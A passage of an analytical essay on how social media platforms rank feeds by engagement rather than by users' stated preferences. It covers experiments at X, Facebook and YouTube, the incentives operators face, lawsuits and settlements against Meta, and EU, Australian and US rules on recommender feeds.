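Newer evidence from X is mixed. In two simultaneous seven-week experiments, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched X's algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed and off for people who had used the algorithmic one. Engagement rose among those who gained the algorithm, but those who lost it showed no comparable change. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes the effect of the chronological feed on engagement in that study as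 mild and not statistically significant. In its own simulation, moving everyone to a chronological feed reduces retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, but engagement rises in about a third of the months.

Part of the difference may come from accounts that people discovered through the algorithm. Users who had the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activist accounts and kept following them after switching to the chronological feed, so the algorithm had partly shaped what they saw there. An operator could find this somewhat reassuring, but a loss too small for an academic study to detect could still cost a large platform hundreds of millions of dollars.

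### When giving up engagement pays later

Operators have also given up engagement more selectively, by demoting posts that attract clicks but disappoint people. Two cases mentioned earlier suggest that this can increase engagement over time. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced watch time by 0.5 per cent at first but had increased it after three months. When Facebook removed many quality terms from some users' ranking, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. The most important of these terms penalised clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements.

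Cunningham's explanation for these results is that engagement measures only how good a post looks before someone has read it. If shops sold apples by appearance alone, he writes, we would get good-looking, bland ones. Readers can't always tell an intriguing true headline from an intriguing false one, so repeated disappointments gradually make them trust both a little less, and that trust also takes time to rebuild.

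Most launch tests last only a week or two, which is too short to see this happen. Suppose an operator demotes clickbait. People immediately spend 0.5 per cent less time on the platform, because they have fewer tempting posts to open. As they find that the remaining posts are worth opening, they visit more, which adds 0.05 percentage points a week. After $t$ weeks, the change in time spent, in per cent, is

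$\Delta(t) = -0.5 + 0.05t$

and the average change over the first $T$ weeks is $-0.5 + 0.025T$.

| Length of test | Change at the end | Average change during the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | −0.40% | −0.45% |
| 10 weeks | 0 | −0.25% |
| 20 weeks | +0.50% | 0 |
| 26 weeks | +0.80% | +0.15% |

A team that tests the change for two weeks sees a clear loss and rejects the change, although later gains would have made up for the loss within six months. Watching the trend wouldn't help much, because the average loss shrinks only from 0.475 per cent in the first week to 0.425 per cent in the second. If the test measures each week's effect to within 0.2 percentage points, it will detect the loss but miss the recovery.

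Cunningham believes that leaders would give up a substantial number of daily users in the short term if they had convincing evidence that they would have more in the long term. But that evidence takes months to collect, and operators often give individual teams short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure. An operator could run a six-month holdout for every promising change, but it would need to keep many groups of users on different versions of the feed, and it would still have to decide which changes look promising after two weeks of bad results.

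Some ranking changes hurt the operator even in the long run. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality posts, which tend to drive people away, from "sensitive" ones, such as nudity, abuse and fiercely partisan politics. Sensitive posts often attract engagement and also keep people coming back, so an operator that demotes them can lose users permanently. Surveys may not justify the loss either, because operators that asked users about such posts were often disappointed to find that people felt fairly positive about them.

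### Hiding toxic posts

Cunningham discusses a 2023 field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues that tried to measure this cost. Participants installed browser software that hid the most toxic posts in their feeds. On Facebook, hiding the most toxic 7 per cent of posts reduced the amount of content people viewed by 20 per cent. Participants also saw fewer advertisements, as one would expect on a platform that places them between posts.

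The effect is surprisingly large. If the software hid seven of the 100 posts someone would normally view and nothing else changed, she would view 93. A 20 per cent drop means she views only 80, so for each post the software hides, she also misses nearly two others that it didn't hide. This could happen if quarrels draw people into reading the replies and then whatever comes next.

Cunningham finds the result odd, partly because of its size and partly because the effects over time looked weak. He also isn't convinced that the researchers ruled out bias from people leaving the study. If heavy users found the filter irritating and dropped out more often than heavy users in the control group, the people left in the filter group would seem to use Facebook less even if the filter had changed nobody's habits.

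Other experiments give little support for such a large loss. The ten-day study on X found no significant effect on engagement from moving hostile posts down, and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge the time people spent rose on one platform and fell on two. Those studies moved or replaced posts, whereas this one removed them, so the results aren't directly comparable. The loss is probably real, but 20 per cent is best treated as a high estimate.

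Operators do accept such costs when someone with power over them objects. Cunningham estimates that content moderation often makes up around 5 per cent of a platform's total costs, although sensitive content typically changes retention by 0.1 per cent or less. Advertisers, app stores, regulators, journalists and employees all press for moderation. A user who would prefer a calmer feed has far less influence, especially if she keeps scrolling through her current feed.

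### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. The change appeared to put users' interests above engagement.

Facebook carried out its shift to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) by changing the weights on engagement. It counted actions such as comments and shares as signs of a meaningful interaction and ranked posts by how many of these actions it expected them to receive. Cunningham treats MSI simply as a measure of engagement. A comment can be a kind word to a friend or an insult to a stranger, and a formula that rewards comments will promote posts that attract either, as X's reply weight did.

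The change had little measurable effect on how people felt about Facebook. Cunningham and colleagues cite several internal studies:

- In a 2018 test against a holdout, MSI ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent.
- A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the recent MSI changes and a six-month holdout.
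- Large samples showed no significant change, or a barely significant one, in whether people were satisfied with the feed, found it relevant or saw people who were important to them.

The last result is the most damaging, because the change was meant to show people more of their friends and family. The well-being result means less, because even large ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so a useful change could easily leave them unchanged.

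The new weights also favoured some bad content. Participants at the workshop had often found that widely shared posts were of lower quality, particularly when the shares came in long chains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter in which people shared posts about the opposing political side roughly twice as often as posts about their own. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, but it did not extend this change to other content.

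MSI also affected how other changes looked. In Facebook's 2018 test of a chronological feed, time spent fell by 3 per cent but MSI fell by about 20 per cent, so a change that might have looked like a modest loss by time spent would have looked like a disaster by MSI. Once an operator measures users' interests by a kind of engagement, any ranking that serves those interests in another way will tend to fail the operator's tests.

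### Would serving users better pay?

Arcamona and colleagues, some of whom worked on Instagram's policies, argue that an operator's interests match its users' in the long run. They say that a company has to keep people satisfied if it wants its platform to last, and that Instagram's goal is to create value for users rather than hold them for as long as possible. They point out that Instagram refuses to recommend sensationalist or misleading posts, however much engagement these attract.

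The clickbait and tabloid cases support the operators' argument. But people can keep returning to a platform without benefiting from it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users stay until the feed is worth nothing to them. The average TikTok user in Bursztyn and colleagues' study would have paid for everyone to quit, yet hadn't left. The interests of operators and users seem to align best when people notice that a post disappointed them and visit less as a result.

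Critics answer that advertising puts users' preferences in conflict with the operator's revenue, because the operator sells its users' time. Suppose that ranking by users' stated preferences would cut the time each person spends by 5 per cent but raise the number of daily users by 2 per cent. The increase in daily users would show that people prefer the new feed, but advertising revenue, if proportional to total time spent, would fall by 3.1 per cent (1.02 × 0.95 = 0.969). To break even, the operator would need 5.3 per cent more daily users. Survey-based changes have so far had much smaller effects. Meta's Retentive Relevance test, for example, raised sessions per user by 0.03 per cent. Advertisers don't always push operators towards engagement, however, because they also want to keep their advertisements away from harmful posts, which gives operators a reason to remove the worst ones.

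Competition could stop an operator from changing even if it wanted to. Suppose two rivals each get 100 hours a month from a typical user. An operator that makes its feed less absorbing loses 10 of these hours, 6 of them to its rival, but gains the equivalent of 7 hours from fewer lawsuits and complaints. The table shows an operator's net result.

| | Rival keeps its ranking | Rival changes too |
|---|---|---|
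| Operator keeps its ranking | 100 | 106 |
| Operator changes | 97 | 103 |

If both operators changed their rankings, each would get 103 instead of 100. But each does better by keeping its current ranking, whatever the other does. An agreement to change together would be unstable, because either operator could get 106 by breaking it.

This argument fits some ranking changes better than others. Facebook and YouTube both demoted low-quality posts without waiting for their rivals and gained from doing so. The argument is more plausible for posts that people enjoy at the time and regret afterwards, because a user who finds fewer of them in one app can open another within seconds. The first platform can then lose that user's time to a rival, along with the advertising revenue it would have brought in.

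### Subscriptions and switching costs

Charging users would remove the operator's direct reward for keeping them on the platform longer. In the example with 5 per cent less time per user and 2 per cent more users, an operator funded by advertising would lose 3.1 per cent of its revenue. An operator funded entirely by fixed-price subscriptions would gain 2 per cent if the extra users paid.

Platforms might keep engagement in the formula even if they relied less on advertising. Cunningham believes that Netflix and Amazon, like social media platforms, rank mainly by predicted engagement, although neither depends on advertising the way Facebook does. A subscription service needs to know whether a customer is likely to cancel, and how much she watches is an early and convenient sign. The service could use her survey answers instead, but it would face the same shortage of answers and slow tests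 as other platforms.

A subscription is also harder to introduce on a social network than on a film service, because some people would leave rather than pay, making the network less useful to their friends who stayed. An operator could avoid this by keeping a free version and selling one without advertisements. But if both versions used the same value function, subscribers would still get the ranking that earns the most from free users. A subscription helps most when the operator also sets a separate objective for subscribers.

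Someone who leaves Instagram loses her friends, followers and years of posts, so she may stay with a feed she dislikes. These switching costs weaken the argument that operators' and users' interests align in the long run, because the operator won't see her dissatisfaction in its retention figures. They might also seem to weaken the competition argument, since an operator whose users can't easily leave could make its feed less absorbing and still keep them.

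People can move their time to another platform without moving their accounts. Many already have several apps on their phones and can shift half an hour from one to another with no effort. An operator therefore loses advertising revenue quickly if its feed becomes less absorbing, but few accounts if the feed becomes less worthwhile. If people could take their friends and posts to another platform more easily, an operator would lose more accounts over a bad feed, but it would still earn more advertising revenue from an absorbing one.

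### Lawsuits over addictive design

Courts have begun to attach a financial cost to keeping people on a platform. Scientific American reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had failed to warn users about the risks. The $6 million award is trivial for either company, but the verdict could matter more if it helps other plaintiffs win. The judge refused to overturn it, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed in July.

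In a later case about harm to children, a New Mexico jury found thousands of violations, which led to a larger penalty against Meta of $375 million. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that in August the judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Later that month, Meta agreed to settle, without admitting wrongdoing, claims by most American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children.

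Meta's settlement, which still needs a court's approval, is partly an attempt to reduce the disadvantage of moving first. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and an overnight block grows from six hours to nine. Meta owes the states $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026).

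Meta (2026) says the protections will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. Meta has an obvious interest in saying so, since it would rather not be the only company with a limit. Still, the states accepted terms that become stricter when rivals join, which suggests they took seriously the risk of teenagers moving to other apps.

The settlement payments alone are unlikely to change how Meta ranks posts. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. The guaranteed payments are about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of that revenue. A ranking change that cost 3.1 per cent of revenue, as in the earlier example, would cost $6.2 billion a year. Meta also owes the settlement for past conduct, regardless of how it ranks posts from now on. To justify the change on legal grounds alone, Meta would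 have to expect the new ranking to save more than $6.2 billion a year in future claims.

The time limits could affect incentives more than the payments do. A teenager who would otherwise spend three hours a day on Instagram reaches the limit after two, so a more absorbing feed earns nothing extra from her. Instagram still earns more by holding the attention of a teenager who spends one hour a day, and of every adult. The limit therefore weakens the incentive to maximize engagement only for the heaviest young users, who arguably need the limit most.

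None of the terms in the Attorney General's summary of the agreement would require Meta to rank posts by what teenagers say they want. Teenagers can choose a non-personalised feed, and parents can make it the default, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. EPIC calls the agreement an improvement but points out that most of its requirements resemble existing state laws and many overlap with what Meta already claims to offer. Meta could comply with all of them without changing the value function for its ordinary feed.

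Lawsuits have a better chance of changing the ranking itself if they reach several operators and treat the choice of objective as part of a product's design. The Los Angeles verdict covered Google as well as Meta. *Meta settles another social media addiction case just before trial* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta's settlement in late October left Snap as the only defendant in another case about addictive design. But settlements bind only the companies that sign them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told reporters that only Congress can make such protections permanent and require them on every platform.

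## What the law makes operators offer

A law can bind rival operators on the same day, so none has to move first. The European Union, Australia and several American states have adopted or proposed rules about feeds, but the rules differ widely in what operators would have to build.

### Explaining the feed and offering another one

The EU's main law on platforms is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 27 requires operators, apart from small firms, to describe in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems. They must name the most significant criteria and explain their relative importance. An operator could do this without publishing any weights, in a paragraph saying that it predicts several kinds of engagement and counts replies more than likes. It must also list the ways users can influence the system, but it doesn't have to create any. Trattner explains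 that if a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, users must have direct access to the setting for choosing between them.

Article 38 applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour, so the value function for this option can't use a $p_k$ estimated from the user's own history.

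Article 38 lets people opt out of personalisation, but the alternative feed can still rank posts by engagement. If the probabilities for the provocation and the photograph in the first section were averages across all users, the provocation would still rank first under X's old weights, and the operator would have profiled nobody. A feed ranked by predicted survey answers would usually not qualify, because predicting from a user's past whether she would find a post worthwhile is profiling.

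### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

People who chose the non-profiled feed on Facebook or Instagram used to lose it when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over this, and on 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Meta had broken the DSA (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). The court also found a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that interferes with people's ability to choose freely (Jahangir, 2025, *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*).

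Meta had to keep Dutch users' choice of feed when they moved between sections or started a new session, and make the option to switch feeds directly accessible on several screens, including the video sections. The penalty for not complying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Another ruling then suspended the order until the end of 2025, which was after the Dutch election that had made the case especially urgent. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026.

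The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and raised the cap on penalties from €5 million to €10 million, because the lower cap gave Meta too little reason to comply. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta, whose revenue in 2025 was about $550 million a day, would reach the new cap after 100 days, and further delay would add no penalties.

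Meta no longer disputed the breach in this appeal but plans to contest it in full proceedings. The judges also left open whether an operator may make the alternative feed worse to use. Bits of Freedom had complained that people who chose that feed lost some functions, but it made no claim about this.

Most Dutch users can now choose between Meta's profiled feed and a chronological feed of accounts they follow, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*. The court's order did not change the formula that ranks the profiled feed.

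### Signals, resets and feedback for minors

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closer to that formula. They distinguish "implicit engagement-based signals", such as viewing time and clicks, from "explicit user-provided signals", such as chosen topics, survey answers and taps on "show me less" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, says no earlier regulatory framework had made this distinction. For users under 18, platforms should give priority to the explicit signals, and use the implicit ones only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests. The guidelines cite Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit and Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, among other research.

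The guidelines would still leave operators a lot of discretion. They don't specify how much weight explicit signals should get in the score, and their definitions don't mention likes. An operator that classed likes as explicit could keep much of its present formula. The guidelines also don't settle how to treat survey prediction models, which use both explicit and implicit signals. KGI has asked the Commission to explain how platforms should use such predictions. Without these predictions, an operator with one survey answer per 10,000 views would have to rely mostly on the topics users have chosen.

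The guidelines also recommend that minors be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have a "swift, direct and lasting impact". To reset a feed, the operator has to discard or ignore the user's history and everything it inferred from it. To make feedback last, it has to store a rejection where later viewing can't overwrite it, as Instagram does with users' edits to their interests. But a reset doesn't change the value function, and as Trattner points out about Instagram's existing reset, the system starts personalising again from whatever the user does next.

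The guidelines are not legally binding (Dreyer, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*), but the Commission consults them when it judges whether platforms meet their binding duty to protect minors. In September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would make some of the guidelines compulsory. Recommender systems would have to stop using implicit engagement signals for minors, and large platforms would have to file audited compliance plans (Rijo, 2026, *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*). The design rules would cover every user the platform hasn't established is an adult (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*), so they would also apply to adults who skip the age check.

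This would be the strongest limit on engagement ranking discussed here, but it would restrict the evidence an operator may use, not what the operator uses it for. An operator could still test different weights on topics and survey answers and keep the ones that brought teenagers back most often.

The Commission can also act against particular feeds under its power over systemic risks. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the DSA. Galissaire lists the recommender system among the features at issue, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports a further step in November.

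### The Digital Fairness Act

For adults, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily streaks. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. A platform could comply on scrolling by adding a stopping point after each batch of posts, without changing which posts it shows or their order.

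The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights network EDRi, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves. Few people changed the default in Meta's test of hidden like counts, which supports her objection.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, argues against the proposal, saying that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction and that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement. Long sessions can mean that people are enjoying themselves. But someone can want a stopping point without being addicted, and a law based on what users say they want wouldn't need proof of addiction.

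A less noticed clause of the proposal, which may matter more for ranking, confirms that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Consumer law protects such decisions from distortion, so a company could treat people unfairly by taking up their time, even if they pay nothing. Someone might then argue that a ranking system's value function is itself an unfair practice, though that would stretch the law well beyond banning fake notifications.

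Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue, its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, more than a year's losses from the hypothetical ranking change in the previous section.

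### Australia's off switch

Australia's government announced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would let users over 16 opt out of recommended posts altogether. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and ask which feed they want as their default, according to Associated Press' *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026). People who opt out would see only posts from accounts they follow, according to Slashdot's *Australia To Let Social Media Users 'Opt Out' of Algorithm-Based Feeds* (2026). Opting out would therefore remove recommended posts from the candidate pool.

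The notification is the best part of the plan because it reaches people who would never open a settings menu. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would still have preferred recommendation to be off by default.

Other critics think an on-off switch is the wrong tool. Someone who wants more posts about painting and fewer arguments would have to choose between engagement ranking and no recommendations. On a service such as Reels, where most videos come from accounts people don't follow, turning recommendations off would leave little to watch. The switch also can't undo the algorithm's earlier effects, since people may keep following accounts it led them to, as they did in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

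### American feed laws and Moody v. NetChoice

California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both signed in 2024, bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, this is a feed that selects or orders other users' posts based on information associated with the user or the user's device. There are exceptions, such as for accounts the user has asked to see.

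Neither definition depends on engagement, and California's explicitly includes information that the user has provided. A feed ranked by a teenager's own survey answers would therefore probably count as addictive, while a feed that showed everyone the most-liked posts would not. These laws could make it harder to replace engagement with stated preferences in the feeds of the users they protect.

New York's Attorney General proposed rules in September 2025, and the state's law takes effect 180 days after she issues the final version. NetChoice, a trade association that represents Meta and Google among others, challenged California's law in court, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand for the time being. The court reasoned that whether a feed is a form of expression depends on how the particular algorithm works, so a challenge to the law as a whole could not settle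 the question. It did block a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own challenges in November 2025.

The appeals court was applying *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. Florida and Texas had limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority also said that a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own standards to decide what appears in a feed and in what order, much as a newspaper editor does. A state can't override those decisions just to get a mix of views it prefers.

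The *Moody* majority said in a footnote that it was not addressing feeds that respond "solely to how users act online". An operator that ranks purely by predicted clicks may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that ranks by its own idea of quality. Facebook's instruction to its engineers to talk about users' preferences and avoid the word "quality" could look unwise for this reason, although *Moody* does protect Facebook's removal and demotion of posts under its own rules.

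If a state required operators to rank by users' answers, it could argue that the requirement favours no viewpoint and that a formula for ranking by clicks carries no message. Operators would reply that choosing what to reward is an editorial judgement, even if users supply the data. *Moody* doesn't settle which side would win.

### What a duty to count preferences would have to specify

None of these laws and proposals specifies what an operator must optimise, and none of the binding rules requires operators to use survey answers. KGI wants the EU to require recommender systems to serve "long-term user value", which it defines as outcomes aligned with users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". A regulator would need much more detail to enforce such a duty.

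A law requiring operators to rank by users' own preferences would first have to specify which preferences count. KGI's definition resembles the "ideal" preferences in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, where targeting them somewhat reduced enjoyment. If the law required only "survey answers", an operator could comply by asking people whether they expect to come back, as Meta did, and would still be predicting retention, so someone other than the operator would have to write the question.

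Lawmakers would then have to specify how to measure compliance. A minimum weight for the survey term would be easy to check, but operators could easily evade it. Suppose an operator gives the survey term the minimum weight of 1 and likes a weight of 0.5. If the survey model gives every post a probability between 0.60 and 0.62, the survey term can separate two posts' scores by at most 0.02. If the predicted probability of a like ranges from 0 to 0.30, likes can separate them by up to 0.15, so likes would still decide most of the order.

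Testing the result would work better. An auditor could randomly assign users to the operator's feed or a reference feed and ask both groups the same question about randomly chosen posts. If about 70 per cent of answers are positive, detecting a difference of two percentage points takes roughly 8,400 answers from each group. At one answer per 10,000 views, that is 84 million views per group, which a large platform could supply quickly. The auditor would also have to follow up with people who stopped using the platform, because otherwise a feed that drove dissatisfied users away could pass.

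The 2023 Twitter audit was close to such a test, with a chronological feed as the reference. Twitter's ranking would have passed a test that averaged over all tweets and failed one that looked at political tweets separately, so the law would have to specify which test applies. A chronological feed is also easy to beat, so a stricter rule could compare the ordinary feed with the best one the operator can build from survey answers, and limit how far the ordinary feed falls short.

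The DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Trattner cites work on whether these audits test actual changes to recommender systems. An auditor who depends on the operator for both fees and data is in a weak position. Recruiting a separate panel and using a browser extension, as the Twitter researchers did, would let the auditor check the feed directly, but only on computers.

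### Objections to such a duty

The most serious objection is that whoever writes the question influences what millions of people read. A government that disliked certain news could choose a question on which that news scores badly, without mentioning any viewpoint. An independent body or a citizens' panel would be safer, but governments can pressure those too.

Users' wishes also conflict with the law's other aims. Some users want to see less of their political opponents, for example, and others enjoy videos about a flat Earth. The law would need exceptions for harmful posts, and the operator would presumably apply them, regaining some of the discretion the duty was meant to remove. The duty also conflicts with privacy, because predicting well what a teenager would say requires a detailed record of what she does. FPF's *Personalization and Youth Online* (2026), a report from an American privacy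 think tank, finds that every available safeguard for minors involves trade-offs.

Finally, if the law fixed a survey question, every creator would optimize for it, and legislators would be slow to replace it. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission update the list of banned designs without a new law. Giving a regulator the same power over survey questions would partly solve the problem, because it could change them as creators adapted, though each change would make it harder to compare results from year to year.

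A legislature could instead require operators to ask a random sample of users a standard question and publish the answers, broken down by type of post. This would probably be easier to defend in an American court than an order about ranking. An operator with poor results could still keep its ranking formula, but the public would be able to see those results.
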